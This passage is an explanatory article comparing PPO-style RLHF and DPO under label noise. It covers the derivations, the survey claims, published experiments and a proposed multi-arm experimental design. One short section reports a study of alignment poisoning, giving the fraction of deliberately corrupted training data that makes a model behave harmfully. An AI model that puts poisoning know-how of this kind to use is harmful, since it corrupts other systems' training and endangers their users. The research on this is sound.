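# Confounds in comparing the robustness of PPO-style RLHF and DPO to label noise

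## The two pipelines and the claim that a reward model absorbs label noise

Preference tuning is a late stage of training that makes a language model write more of what people prefer, after it has learned to predict text and follow instructions. It uses thousands of comparisons, in each of which a person, or another model standing in for one, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate network to predict these marks, then trains the language model to score well on that network, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced as a simpler method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), trains the language model on the comparisons themselves with a classification loss.

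Some preference labels are wrong because labelers misread, tire or click the wrong box. Survey articles often say that PPO-style RLHF copes with these errors better than DPO because it uses a separate reward model. That may be true, but the two methods also differ in several other ways, any of which could make one look more robust than the other.

### From preference pairs to PPO

A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with two responses: $y_w$, which the labeler preferred (the chosen response), and $y_l$, the rejected one. Both methods interpret pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$, and that only the gap between two scores determines how often labelers prefer one response to the other:

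$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the two scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, and DPO relies on this.

A reward model is a network that estimates the hidden scores. In the usual construction, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, developers take the supervised fine-tuned language model and add a linear layer that outputs a single number. They then train it to minimize

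$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

which shrinks as the chosen response outscores the rejected one by a wider margin.

With the reward model fixed, the language model, now called the policy $\pi_\theta$, goes into reinforcement learning. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

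The first term rewards high scores. The second penalizes the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the fine-tuned model from which training started. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing strange responses for which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

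PPO optimizes this objective by trial and error. In each round, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The training code then subtracts β times the log ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, so a response that the reference policy would rarely generate loses points. Another network, the value model, predicts how much reward to expect. Responses that beat the prediction become more likely, and those that fall short become less likely. PPO also clips its updates, so changing a token's probability by more than 10% or 20% in one update brings no further gain at the settings that *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) calls typical. The updated policy then generates the responses for the next round. This on-policy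 sampling needs prompts but no further labels.

### How DPO does without the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues started from the same KL-penalized objective. For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximizes it has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In words: take the reference policy, multiply the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute for text. The trick is to solve for the reward instead:

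$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between their scores, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of the optimal one gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big)$$

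The DPO loss is the reward model loss with the reward model's score replaced by an implicit reward, β times the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Under ideal conditions, PPO-style RLHF and DPO produce the same policy, but a real training run isn't guaranteed to meet those conditions.

The algebra in one secondary source conflicts with the original DPO derivation. In their section on DPO, Srivastava and Aggarwal write the optimum with $\exp(\beta r)$, which would mean that a larger β lets the policy move further from the reference policy. In the original derivation, and in their own section on PPO, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

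### One pair through both pipelines

Take a prompt that asks for a one-sentence summary of an email. Response A has the right day for the meeting, response B has the wrong one, and the labeler marks A. (The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.)

PPO-style RLHF uses the pair to train the reward model. Suppose that, partway through training, the model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5. The gap is −0.3, so the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is 43% and the loss is 0.85. The gradient step raises A's score and lowers B's. In the PPO stage, the policy generates new summaries, of this email or of others, and the pair affects them only through the small change it made to the reward model's weights.

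DPO trains the policy directly on the pair. At the start the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero, the predicted preference for A is 50% and the loss is 0.69. The gradient makes A's exact wording more likely and B's less likely. Suppose that after some steps A is twice as likely as under the reference policy and B half as likely. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are then +0.07 and −0.07, and the predicted preference for A is 53%. To reach 90%, the odds of A against B have to be about 3.5 billion times what they were under the reference policy. Because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens (word pieces), small changes per token are enough. If each response has 100 tokens, each token's probability has to rise by about 11% in A and fall by about 11% in B.

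If the labeler marks B by mistake, the reward model learns to score wrong-day summaries a little higher. The policy picks up the error only if some of its own summaries get the day wrong and the reward model scores those above the others. DPO instead pushes the policy directly toward B's wording. The intuition behind the surveys' claim is that, in PPO-style RLHF, the error reaches the policy only through a reward model that has also fitted thousands of other pairs.

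However, the DPO policy has fitted those thousands of other pairs too. The two loss functions also weight pairs in the same way. Rafailov and colleagues show that the DPO gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w))$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. The gradient of the reward model loss has the same factor, with explicit scores in place of implicit ones. In both methods, pairs that the model currently ranks against their label therefore count for more. Suppose either model has learned from correct pairs to score right-day summaries 2 higher than wrong-day ones. A correctly labeled pair then has weight 0.12, and a mislabeled one has weight 0.88. If a reward model does resist wrong labels better, the reason must be how the network generalizes or what happens to its scores afterward.

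### Label noise and robustness

Label noise means that some preference pairs have the wrong response marked as "preferred". The flip rate ε is the share of pairs whose label is reversed. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses the standard random version, in which every label flips with the same probability ε, which is below one half, the point at which labels would carry no information.

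Label flips add noise beyond the ordinary disagreement that both loss functions account for. Under Bradley-Terry, with a score gap of 1, 27% of unflipped labels favor the lower-scoring response. A 20% flip rate lowers the higher-scoring response's win rate from 73% to 64%, so a scorer fitted without correcting for flips will underestimate the gap.

A method's robustness loss is its performance when trained on clean labels minus its performance when trained on labels flipped at rate ε. Experimenters measure both with a gold judge, a model or rule that they treat as the true preference and keep out of training. Suppose a PPO-trained model wins 80% of comparisons with clean labels and 70% with noisy ones, while a DPO-trained model wins 65% and 62%. PPO gives the better model in both conditions, but DPO is more robust because its win rate falls by 3 points rather than 10.

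People easily confuse a method's overall performance with its robustness to label noise. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, report that PPO beat DPO in all their experiments, from dialogue to competitive programming. That result matters to someone choosing a method, but it doesn't show how much worse either method would perform if a fifth of the labels were wrong.

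### The claim and the evidence cited for it

Srivastava and Aggarwal write that DPO is prone to overfitting noisy datasets because it lacks the "smoothing effect provided by a separately trained reward model". They argue that a reward model typically uses a sigmoid or tanh output to keep its scores in a limited range, such as −3 to 3, while DPO's log ratio has no limit, so a single wrong label can drive the implicit reward toward infinity. They conclude that DPO's weak robustness to label noise is the main barrier to replacing PPO with it where data are plentiful and noisy.

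The mechanism does not fit the standard reward model, because the linear output layer that Rafailov and colleagues describe has no upper or lower limit. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero, but shifting doesn't cap them. The reward model loss, like the DPO loss, can always fall further if the gap on a mislabeled pair grows. A developer can build a reward model with bounded scores, but that is a design choice and does not follow from using a separate network.

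For the smoothing effect, Srivastava and Aggarwal cite *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which is about verbosity. Liu and colleagues argue that differences in length skew DPO training because the gradient depends on the relative probabilities of the two responses, and long responses have much lower probabilities than short ones. Their experiments compare a corrected version of DPO with standard DPO and four other methods, all of which learn offline from a fixed set of pairs. Because the comparison includes no PPO-trained model, the results can't show that a reward model has a smoothing effect. The survey also cites Chowdhury and colleagues for the point that flipped labels can distort what DPO learns. Chowdhury and colleagues trained both pipelines on data with flipped labels, and PPO lost more than DPO.

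The other survey, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), states that the separate reward model in RLHF can learn general preferences and apply them to unfamiliar data, "effectively smoothing out noisy labels in the training data", whereas the DPO policy overfits its pairs. The survey cites two works for the smoothing. In one, *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, Jia (2024) trained a reward model on several domains so that it would guide a policy well in new ones, and tested it on 22 held-out distributions of sentiment and question-answering text. That study tests the effect of a change of domain, not of wrong labels. The survey elsewhere summarizes the other work, by Li, Xu and Yu, as an analysis of the errors that come from optimizing a policy only on offline preference data.

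Their evidence that DPO is sensitive to noise is similarly indirect. They cite Xu and colleagues, who argue that DPO can raise the probability of responses that no preference pair covers, and Lin and colleagues, who found, according to the survey, that implicit rewards were on average 3% less accurate than explicit reward models across five unfamiliar settings. A scorer that generalizes better to new data might also be better at correcting for occasional wrong labels, so these results give a reason to suspect that the claim is true, but they don't test it.

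Xiao and colleagues also list six ways the methods differ, including sampling strategy and training cost, but still attribute the noise tolerance to the reward model alone.

### What else could produce the same result

Suppose a careful experiment did find a smaller robustness loss for PPO-style RLHF. At least seven differences between the pipelines could be responsible, alone or together:

- Separate scorer: RLHF fits the noisy labels in a network that never writes text, while DPO fits them in the policy itself.
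- Source of responses: PPO trains on what the current policy has just written, while standard DPO trains on responses collected beforehand.
- Extra prompts: the PPO stage can use prompts that have no labels, so more of its training may come from outside the noisy dataset.
- Compute: a PPO run generates text and keeps more networks in play, so it usually costs more than a DPO run on the same pairs.
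- Model size: a reward model can be larger than the policy it trains, whereas in DPO the scorer and the policy are one network.
- Regularization: PPO applies the KL penalty to the policy's own samples, while DPO applies β only through the responses in the dataset.
- Tuning: settings and stopping points decide how closely a method fits its wrong labels, and experimenters may search harder for one method than for the other.

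## What the published noise comparisons measured

These differences need to be separated only if wrong labels actually hurt PPO-style RLHF less than DPO. Two 2024 studies flipped labels at random, trained models with both methods and reported a number for each method. They reached opposite results, but they measured different things.

### Two studies with opposite results

In *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (2024), Kong, Xu and colleagues tested a way to find and repair flipped labels, using plain DPO and PPO as baselines. They trained Llama2-7B on Golden HH, a dataset of short conversations about helpful and harmless behavior, with 12,066 training pairs and 654 test pairs. As the flip rate rose from 10% to 40%, DPO's score fell from 92.53% to 53.15%, while the score reported for PPO fell only from 96.64% to 86.29%.

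Chowdhury and colleagues used a much simpler task, continuing a movie review so that it sounds positive. They took the first 20 tokens of reviews from the IMDb website, had a fine-tuned gpt2-large (a small model from 2019) write four continuations of each, and paired these up. They used a sentiment classifier as the gold judge to label the better review in each pair, kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and then flipped labels with 40% probability. With clean labels, reviews from both methods scored 0.99 out of 1. With flipped labels, DPO's reviews averaged 0.88 and PPO's 0.78, so the robustness loss was 0.11 for DPO and 0.21 for PPO.

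| | Kong and colleagues | Chowdhury and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Dialogue | Positive movie reviews |
| Model | Llama2-7B | gpt2-large |
| Training pairs | 12,066 | 10,000 |
| Flip rates | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 0%, 40% |
| Basis of the DPO score | Probably the ranking of test pairs | Generated reviews |
| Basis of the PPO score | The reward model's ranking of test pairs | Generated reviews |
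| DPO result | 92.53% at 10% flips, 53.15% at 40% | 0.99 clean, 0.88 at 40% flips |
| PPO result | 96.64% at 10% flips, 86.29% at 40% | 0.99 clean, 0.78 at 40% flips |

### A PPO score without a PPO policy

Kong and colleagues call both of their scores "reward accuracy". For PPO, this is the reward model's accuracy as a classifier, meaning how often it scores the chosen response in a test pair above the rejected one. The comparison includes no PPO-trained policy, and because the reward model is trained before PPO begins, PPO's effect on the policy can't change this score.

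Their definition for DPO is harder to interpret, but the score is most likely the share of test pairs in which the policy's implicit reward is higher for the chosen response. They describe it as the "winning rate of policy generations against the selected preferences on the test dataset", which suggests comparing newly generated text with the chosen responses, but they don't name a judge for that comparison. The numbers also look like ranking accuracy. DPO's score falls to about 50%, which is what guessing would achieve on pairs, and DPO trained on their repaired labels reaches 97.51%, which would be a remarkably high win rate for a 7B model.

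If the DPO score is a classification accuracy, the two scores are comparable, because both measure classifiers trained on equally noisy pairs. If it is a win rate for generated text, the 33-point difference with 40% of labels flipped has no clear meaning.

The result does favor the reward model as a classifier. If similar pairs deserve the same label, a model that ranked each test pair by copying the label of the single most similar training pair would be right about 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time at the four flip rates. DPO scored 92.5%, 82.6%, 68.5% and 53.2%, so it did no better than copying at the two highest flip rates. The reward model scored 96.6%, 92.7%, 90.2% and 86.3%, so it must have averaged out many of the errors. This is the smoothing that the surveys describe, but it doesn't follow that a separate network caused it.

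The choice of dataset also makes the fall look steep. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that flips reduce accuracy more sharply on Golden HH than on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, because the chosen and rejected responses in Golden HH differ more. In Kong and colleagues' own results with phi-2, a smaller model, DPO similarly lost 38 points on Golden HH between 10% and 40% flips, but 15 points on OASST1, a harder set of assistant conversations. However, it started at only 67% on OASST1, just 17 points above chance. DPO lost 88% of its lead over chance on Golden HH and 86% on OASST1.

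Kong and colleagues also give no results for unflipped labels, so nobody can calculate the robustness loss from their tables. The tables show only how much further each classifier fell after the first 10% of flips.

### Training settings

The appendix by Kong and colleagues lists a β of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.0003 and a batch size of 20 for every baseline method. All other settings, including the number of epochs (passes through the data), follow the defaults of TRL, a widely used training library.

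Using the same β and learning rate for both methods doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In DPO, β determines how far the policy has to move to fit a pair, but the reward model loss doesn't contain β. Because the two losses differ, a learning rate that suits the reward model may also be too high for DPO and make it memorize wrong labels. Readers can't tell whether this happened when each method is tested at only one learning rate.

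Chowdhury and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for DPO and 0.0000141 for both the reward model and PPO, a 71-fold difference. They trained the DPO policy and the reward model for 1,000 steps each, with 16 pairs per step, and then ran PPO for one epoch. They therefore compared two particular training recipes, either of which could have been a poor choice for its method.

Training length alone can change how much a policy's win rate drops when labels are noisy. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports win rates for DPO policies against a policy trained by DPO on clean labels for two epochs. After two epochs, the win rate was 50.0% with clean labels and 34.5% with 30% of labels flipped, a drop of 15.5 points. After one epoch, the win rates were 37.8% and 26.4%, a drop of 11.4 points. DPO therefore looked more robust after one epoch, with a drop about 4 points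 smaller, although the one-epoch model was worse at every flip rate.

### Ranking pairs and writing text

Classification accuracy and the quality of the generated text can change independently. Accuracy depends only on which of two existing responses gets the higher score, while users see what the policy writes.

Random flips show this most clearly in the ideal case, where the data are unlimited and training is perfect. Let $p$ be the probability that a labeler without flips prefers the better response. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, show that a reward model and a DPO policy both learn to predict the same distorted probability:

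$$p_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

As long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped, the better response keeps the higher score, so accuracy doesn't fall, but the gap between the scores shrinks. In the earlier example, a 40% flip rate lowers the learned probability from 73% to 54.6% and the gap from its true value of 1 to 0.19.

The ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the better response over the worse one by $\exp(\text{gap}/\beta)$. With β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000 with clean labels and 6 with flipped ones. The flips leave accuracy unchanged but make the policy write the worse response far more often. The effect is the same for PPO-style RLHF and DPO, so neither has a theoretical advantage.

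It also means that the drops in accuracy Kong and colleagues measured must come from finite data and imperfect training, so the training details matter more when interpreting their result.

A policy can also rank pairs accurately while generating poor responses. Suppose DPO makes the chosen response half as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely. The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but the probability they lost moves to other text, which may be worse than either. Likewise, a reward model can rank the test pairs correctly and still overrate strange responses that the policy produces during PPO training.

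The link between accuracy on clean pairs and the quality of generated text seems to vary in strength. Chowdhury and colleagues saw a strong correlation in their experiments, whereas Tang and colleagues found only a weak one. Anyone using accuracy as a substitute for text quality should first check that the two are correlated on their task.

### One training run and one PPO checkpoint

Chowdhury and colleagues measured the more useful outcome, since the same judge scored text from both policies. But they took very few measurements. They scored the DPO policy every 200 steps, and its average fell from 0.93 to 0.72, then rose to 0.88 and stayed there for the last three measurements. They report only one score for PPO, 0.78, from the end of a single epoch.

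Stopping DPO at step 400 would have given it a robustness loss of 0.27 and made PPO look more robust. Later measurements suggest the dip was temporary. No similar series exists for PPO, which might have recovered with a second epoch or got worse by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

The ± values reported with the results, 0.32 for DPO and 0.41 for PPO, are standard deviations across the generated reviews, not uncertainties in the averages. The average scores were 0.88 for DPO and 0.78 for PPO. For scores between 0 and 1, the largest possible standard deviations at those averages are about 0.32 and 0.41, and they occur when every score is either 0 or 1. Nearly all the reviews must therefore have been clearly positive or clearly negative, with about 12% of DPO's and 22% of PPO's negative.

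The difference of 0.10 comes from single training runs and might not recur with a new random seed. DPO's average moved by 0.21 between two checkpoints of the same run, so the 0.10 difference is weak evidence.

Both methods reached 0.99 with clean labels, so the task may also be too easy to show whether one is considerably better on harder writing.

### The same correction for both methods

Both teams also tested a loss function that uses an estimate of the flip rate to cancel the average effect of the flips. They call the corrected methods rDPO and rPPO. These are the accuracies that Kong and colleagues report for Llama2-7B on Golden HH, together with those for IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss and also has no reward model:

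| Training method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.53% | 82.62% | 68.50% | 53.15% |
| Reward model for PPO | 96.64% | 92.71% | 90.21% | 86.29% |
| rDPO | 96.65% | 95.22% | 93.90% | 90.45% |
| Reward model for rPPO | 95.92% | 93.73% | 92.05% | 90.62% |
| IPO | 98.07% | 92.73% | 79.17% | 61.64% |

With the correction, the difference at 40% flips shrinks from 33 points to 0.2, well within the standard deviations of 1.9 points for rDPO and 5.3 for rPPO. At the lower flip rates, rDPO is slightly ahead.

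If the DPO scores are ranking accuracies, this is strong evidence against the simplest version of the surveys' claim. The rDPO policy is the same kind of network as the DPO policy and has no separate reward model, yet it ranked 90% of test pairs correctly after training with 40% of the labels wrong. DPO's collapse therefore depends on the loss function and how training fits it, and using the policy as the scorer doesn't make it inevitable. IPO matches the reward model up to a 20% flip rate, which supports the same conclusion, but it does much worse at higher rates.

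The comparison still includes no PPO-trained policy, so it can't show that policies trained with the two methods would write equally good text. It also gives both methods the flip rate, which developers often don't know because estimating it requires some pairs with trustworthy labels. The correction doesn't always help, either. When Kong and colleagues trained phi-2 on OASST1, rDPO did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate, with 45.20% against 52.42% at 40% flips. They report no PPO results for that dataset.

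Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected methods allow a comparison of generated text. The correction raised DPO's average from 0.88 to 0.99 and PPO's from 0.78 to 0.94, which halved DPO's lead from 0.10 to 0.05.

### The poisoning comparison

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that poisoning, or deliberately corrupting, 0.5% of the training data can be enough to make a DPO-trained model behave harmfully, compared with at least 4% for PPO. But the PPO figure comes from an earlier paper by Rando and Tramèr, and the DPO figure assumes an attacker who selects especially influential examples. When Pathmanathan and colleagues corrupted randomly chosen examples, DPO also needed about 4% to 5%. They note that selecting examples by their reward gap had not helped against PPO in the earlier work, so PPO may resist targeted attacks better,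 though that wouldn't make it better at coping with accidental labeling errors.

### Later comparisons

The same paper has a more direct test in an appendix. Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned a random 10% of the data, then trained the reward model and PPO for one epoch each and DPO for two, so both pipelines had two in total. A reward model trained on clean data scored the policies' responses, and the two methods performed similarly. This is fairer than comparing numbers from different papers, but it covers only one corruption rate, and the corruption was part of an attack.

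Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) also used both methods in *Two Minds Better Than One*, to test a way of filtering out bad labels in which two models check each other's training data. They had GPT-4 judge text from the trained policies, but compared PPO policies with other PPO policies and DPO policies with other DPO-type policies. Their results therefore don't show whether plain PPO or plain DPO loses more to label noise.

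These results show that generalizing from one dataset or one type of score can be misleading. With 20% of labels flipped, plain DPO's win rate fell from 86.0% to 83.5% on prompts about helpfulness and from 71.0% to 69.5% on prompts about harmlessness. Those losses are small. At the same flip rate, Kong and colleagues' DPO policy had already become much less accurate, although the data and models differ.

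Zhang and colleagues' reward models varied even more. One used Skywork-Reward, a carefully curated dataset, and scored 83.85% on a separate benchmark when trained on the original labels and 60.60% when 40% of them were flipped. Another was trained on the HH-RLHF dialogue dataset, and its score on the same benchmark fell only from 66.53% to 64.42%. Both were ordinary reward models with the same 3-billion-parameter base, so using a reward model doesn't guarantee a particular amount of smoothing.

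None of these comparisons between PPO and DPO scored generated text from both methods at several flip rates and over repeated training runs. For now, the best evidence for the surveys' claim is that one reward model classified pairs much better than one DPO policy. The studies that compared generated text found either an advantage for DPO or no clear difference.

### How to read a comparison table

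These questions help to establish what a published table can show:

- Does each score describe the ranking of existing pairs or the quality of new text? For new text, look for the name of the judge and what the responses competed against.
- Would the PPO score change if the experimenters skipped PPO? If not, it describes the reward model.
- Did the same team train both methods on the same flipped pairs? A number taken from another paper brings that paper's model, data and settings with it.
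- Is there a result for the original labels? Without one, you can compare performance at a given flip rate but can't calculate the robustness loss.
- How close are the scores to their limits? A method that starts near chance has little to lose, and a task on which every method scores 99% can hide large differences.
- What does the ± value cover? Only variation across repeated training runs shows whether the ranking of the methods is likely to hold up.
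- When did training stop, and who chose that point? If there are results from several checkpoints, see whether the order changes between them.
- Did both methods get the same help, such as a corrected loss or a clean validation set? Comparing a corrected version of one method with the plain version of the other mostly tests the correction.
- Do the settings suit each method? Identical learning rates can be as unfair as different ones, so look for results at more than one.

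## Choosing training arms that separate the causes

Plain DPO and PPO-style RLHF differ in the scorer, the source of the training responses and the loss function, so even a precise comparison of the two can't show which difference mattered. An experimenter can find out by also training intermediate versions that turn one method into the other in small steps, and measuring how much wrong labels reduce each version's performance. Experimenters call each version an arm, as in a medical trial.

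### The six arms

Every arm starts from the same fine-tuned model and depends on the same preference pairs, with the same labels flipped:

- Arm A, plain DPO, trains on the noisy pairs as they are.
- Arm B, relabeled DPO, trains on the same pairs with new labels. A reward model that has learned from the noisy labels picks the winner of each pair.
- Arm C, DPO on fresh pairs, uses the same reward model but new responses. Before training, the starting policy writes two responses to each prompt, and the reward model picks the winner.
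- Arm D, online DPO, also uses this reward model, but the current policy keeps writing new pairs throughout training.
- Arm E, PPO, trains the policy on the reward model's scores for its own responses.
- Arm F, self-scored online DPO, works like arm D without a separate reward model. The finished policy from arm A picks the winners with its implicit reward.

The path A, B, C, D, E adds the reward model first and PPO last, while the path A, F, D adds online training first, then the reward model.

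PPO comes last because the other changes are easier to study with a single loss function. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) likewise used one DPO-like loss for both online and offline training, because PPO needs on-policy samples by design and they saw no clear way to run it on a fixed dataset.

Arm F uses a method from *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), in which the implicit reward of a policy already trained with DPO labels new pairs. The experimenter should freeze this scorer. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) let a policy score its own responses during training. Training failed to converge on two of four tasks and went badly on a third, though this version did best on the fourth. They suspect that the policy's noisy labels fed back into its own scoring.

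### What each step changes

No step changes only one thing:

| Step | Intended change | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | The reward model's labels replace the noisy ones | Ordinary disagreement between labelers disappears too |
| B to C | The starting policy's responses replace those in the dataset | The reward model has to score unfamiliar text |
| C to D | The policy trains on what it currently writes | The responses drift further from the reward model's training data |
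| D to E | PPO replaces the DPO loss | The size of each score matters, and PPO adds a value model and its own settings |
| A to F | The policy trains on what it currently writes | A trained scorer replaces the original labels |
| F to D | A separate reward model replaces the implicit reward | The two scorers may differ in size and tuning |

Relabeling, the step from A to B, can add wrong labels as well as remove them. Suppose the reward model picks the better response in 80% of pairs after training on 40% flips, and in 95% after training on clean labels. Relabeling then cuts the share of wrong labels from 40% to 20% in the noisy condition but raises it from 0% to 5% in the clean one. Both changes shrink the robustness loss, but only the first is an improvement. Readers therefore need the clean and noisy results for each arm as well as the difference between them.

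Relabeling helps more often when a model can spot wrong labels accurately. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, at most half of the pairs that the method flagged as flipped were actually flipped. Reversing every flagged label would have broken at least as many labels as it fixed, so the method gives suspect pairs less weight. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that relabeling worked better on two public datasets that already contained labeling errors. The researchers reversed every label that their model disagreed with, which was 25% of the labels in a dialogue dataset and 20% in a summarization dataset. DPO then produced better policies than it did with the original labels. They didn't add flips at a known rate, so the result doesn't give a robustness loss.

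The experimenter must decide in advance how to train arm B's reward model and how to turn its scores into labels. The reward model may memorize the wrong labels it is supposed to correct, and B will then look like A even if the same model would score new responses well. Training one reward model on each half of the data and using it to relabel the other half avoids this, though each model then sees fewer pairs. If the response with the higher score is always labeled the winner, a response that 73% of labelers prefer wins every time, which removes ordinary disagreement along with the flips. Reward model distillation, a relative of arm B, avoids hard labels by training the policy to match the gaps between scores.

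The step to fresh responses, from B to C, is easier to interpret if both arms have the same prompts and the same number of pairs. Its size depends on where the original responses came from. If the starting policy wrote them, arm C is just a new draw from the same source. If people or stronger models wrote them, the step also changes their quality and style. (Tang and colleagues ran a near relative of arm C, training on a shuffled copy of the pairs from an online run.)

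Online training, the step from C to D, may also make the reward model less reliable. In online DPO runs with a fixed reward model, Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current responses generally fell during training, at times to about 50%, no better than guessing. The step therefore measures the benefit of on-policy sampling minus the harm from a less accurate reward model.

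Switching to PPO, from D to E, changes how the policy uses the scores. In the ideal case described earlier, flipping 40% of labels shrinks a score gap of 1 to 0.19. Online DPO uses only the order of the two scores, so the shrinkage doesn't affect it. PPO uses the scores themselves, and with gaps about five times smaller, the same β holds the policy about five times more tightly to the reference policy. That could lower the win rate or protect the policy from the reward model's mistakes. Some PPO code rescales the rewards, which removes much of this effect, so anyone reporting the experiment should say whether their code does this.

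Swapping the scorer, from F to D, is the most direct test of the surveys' claim, because both arms train online with the same loss. The evidence from experiments without added flips is mixed. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that implicit rewards were less accurate and concluded that repeated rounds of DPO should use a separate reward model. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model and a separate DPO model on the same human-style labels, used each to label new pairs for a policy, and found that the two scorers did about equally well overall. Both scorers in that experiment kept receiving correct new labels during training, which arms D and F don't allow.

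### Splitting the difference into steps

Write $J_k(\varepsilon)$ for arm $k$'s performance at flip rate ε. In symbols, its robustness loss is

$$L_k(\varepsilon) = J_k(0) - J_k(\varepsilon)$$

If PPO is more robust than plain DPO, $L_A - L_E$ is positive. It splits into four steps:

$$L_A - L_E = (L_A - L_B) + (L_B - L_C) + (L_C - L_D) + (L_D - L_E)$$

The losses for B, C and D each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The steps therefore always add up to the total, even if the experimenter ran an arm badly, so a correct sum is not evidence that the experiment is sound.

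If $J$ is a win rate, every arm has to face the same opponent. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* uses a DPO policy trained on clean labels, which would work for all six arms. If each arm instead faced its own clean-label version, every method would have a 50% win rate on clean labels, which would hide any differences between the methods there.

Here is an invented example, with win rates against one fixed opponent:

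| Arm | Clean labels | 40% flips | Robustness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain DPO | 60% | 46% | 14 points |
| B, relabeled DPO | 61% | 50% | 11 points |
| C, DPO on fresh pairs | 63% | 54% | 9 points |
| D, online DPO | 68% | 61% | 7 points |
| E, PPO | 69% | 62% | 7 points |
| F, self-scored online DPO | 66% | 57% | 9 points |

With 40% of labels flipped, PPO beats plain DPO by 16 points. PPO is already 9 points ahead with clean labels, so only 7 of the 16 points come from PPO losing less than DPO when labels are flipped.

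Along the route through B, the 7 points split into 3 for relabeling with the reward model, 2 for fresh responses, 2 for online training, and 0 for PPO. Along the route through F, they split into 5 for self-scored online training, 2 for replacing the implicit reward with the reward model, and 0 for PPO. The reward model therefore accounts for 3 points by the first route and 2 by the second.

Both numbers are correct. The reward model prevents a loss of 3 points when the policy learns from old responses, and 2 when it learns from its own. The second number is smaller because, in this example, online training already prevents some of the same damage. Averaging the two to get 2.5 points hides how much the reward model's effect depends on the rest of the pipeline. It's more informative to report both, and to say which comparison the experimenter chose as the main one before seeing the results.

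Percentages are riskier because steps can be negative. "The reward model explains 43% of the difference" makes sense for 3 out of 7 points. But if relabeling saved 6 points and PPO then lost 5 of them, the reward model would "explain" 600% of a 1-point difference. The total can also be negative. In the movie review experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, $L_A - L_E$ was −0.10, so there was no PPO advantage to divide.

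### How many prompts the test needs

Small differences between robustness losses are hard to measure because each one depends on four win rates. Near 50%, a win rate from 1,000 independent prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/1000}$, or 1.6 points. Combining four of them doubles that:

$$\mathrm{SE}(L_A - L_E) \approx \sqrt{\frac{4 \times 0.25}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

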